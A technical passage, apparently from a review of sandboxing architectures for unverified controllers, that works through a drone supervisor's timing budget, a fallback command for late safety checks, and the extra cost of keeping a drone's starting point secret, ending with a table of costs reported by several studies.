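| Operation | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors and estimate the state | 20 ms | Assumption |
| Compute the network's command and pass it to the supervisor | 4 ms | Slowest case for the pendulum |
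| Check safety on both axes, one after the other | 37 ms | Real quadrotor, average plus six standard deviations |
| Find a reply for the twin | 10 ms | Assumption |
| Send the command to the motors | 5 ms | Assumption |
| Reserve | 24 ms | |

The safety check has by far the largest allowance, although it takes less than 8 milliseconds on average. Its times vary a lot, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 2.8 milliseconds on the two axes. A margin of six standard deviations does not guarantee that every check finishes in time, so the designer should also measure the slowest case on the drone's own computer. If that computer were three times slower than the desktop, the check's allowance would be 111 milliseconds, which is longer than the whole step.

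The reserve would cover the 19-millisecond delay of the fastest encrypted controller that Jang considered, but not the 81-millisecond delay of the next fastest.

The supervisor should compute the safe fallback command, which takes only a few multiplications, before it starts the check. If the check has not finished by the deadline, the supervisor sends the fallback to the drone. A late check then counts as a rejection, so a slow computer lowers the acceptance rate instead of making the drone unsafe.

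The model also has to include the delay. The operations in the table take 76 milliseconds, and a drone flying at 3 metres per second moves 23 cm in that time. But the drone's equations assume that each command takes effect at the moment of measurement. A simple solution is to apply every command at the start of the next step. The supervisor then uses the current command to predict where the drone will be when that step starts, and checks the new command from there.

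### What secrecy adds to the cost of safety

None of the sandbox studies measures how much secrecy costs on top of safety, not even the secret-start experiment by Zhong and colleagues.

The unavoidable extra cost for their drone can be worked out by hand. With only the safety monitor switched on, the drone's speed on each axis stays below about 2.76 metres per second near the centre, where all flights begin. A hypothetical twin starts at rest at the nearest non-secret point. On each axis, it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until it matches the drone's speed, then copies the drone's commands.

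The drone starts at most 0.5 m ahead of its twin on one axis and 0.25 m on the other, and at most 0.85 m/s faster on each. Even at maximum acceleration, it gains only another 0.99 m on each axis before the twin matches its speed. The gaps are then at most 1.49 m and 1.24 m, so the two are at most 1.94 m apart. The observer cannot distinguish positions up to 2 m apart, so the starting point stays secret.

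In this experiment, the safety monitor alone would therefore have protected the secret from an observer who knows only how the drone moves. This also explains why flights without the sandbox leaked. The full-thrust flight that leaks at step 18 would have reached 4.45 metres per second by then, well above the speed limit of 3.

Any rejections that the security monitor added were therefore due to the method, not to secrecy itself. For example, the monitor rejected the ninth full-thrust command even though the flight could still have had a twin.

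If a more precise observer could distinguish positions more than 1 m apart, the same full-thrust flight would reveal its starting point after six steps, at a speed of only 2.05 metres per second. To keep the starting point secret, the supervisor would then have to reject some safe commands.

A researcher could measure this loss in general by flying the same missions with two sandboxes, one designed only for safety and one designed for both requirements, and comparing how much each reduces task performance. This would require a figure for task performance, which all the main studies lack.

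| Study | Costs reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*: heater and traffic light | Acceptance rate, average time per check | Loss on the task, slowest check |
| *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*: electric motor | Acceptance rate, average time per check for six grid sizes | Average error in following the target speed, slowest check |
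| Zhong and colleagues: quadrotor following a vehicle | Acceptance rate, average and spread of the time per check, hours of computation in advance | Average distance from the vehicle, slowest check |
| *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*: pendulum and wheeled robot | Slowest measured cycle for the pendulum, processor cores used | Share of time under the fallback, power consumption |
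| Zhong and colleagues: drone with a secret start | Acceptance rate | Tracking error, number of rejections by each monitor |
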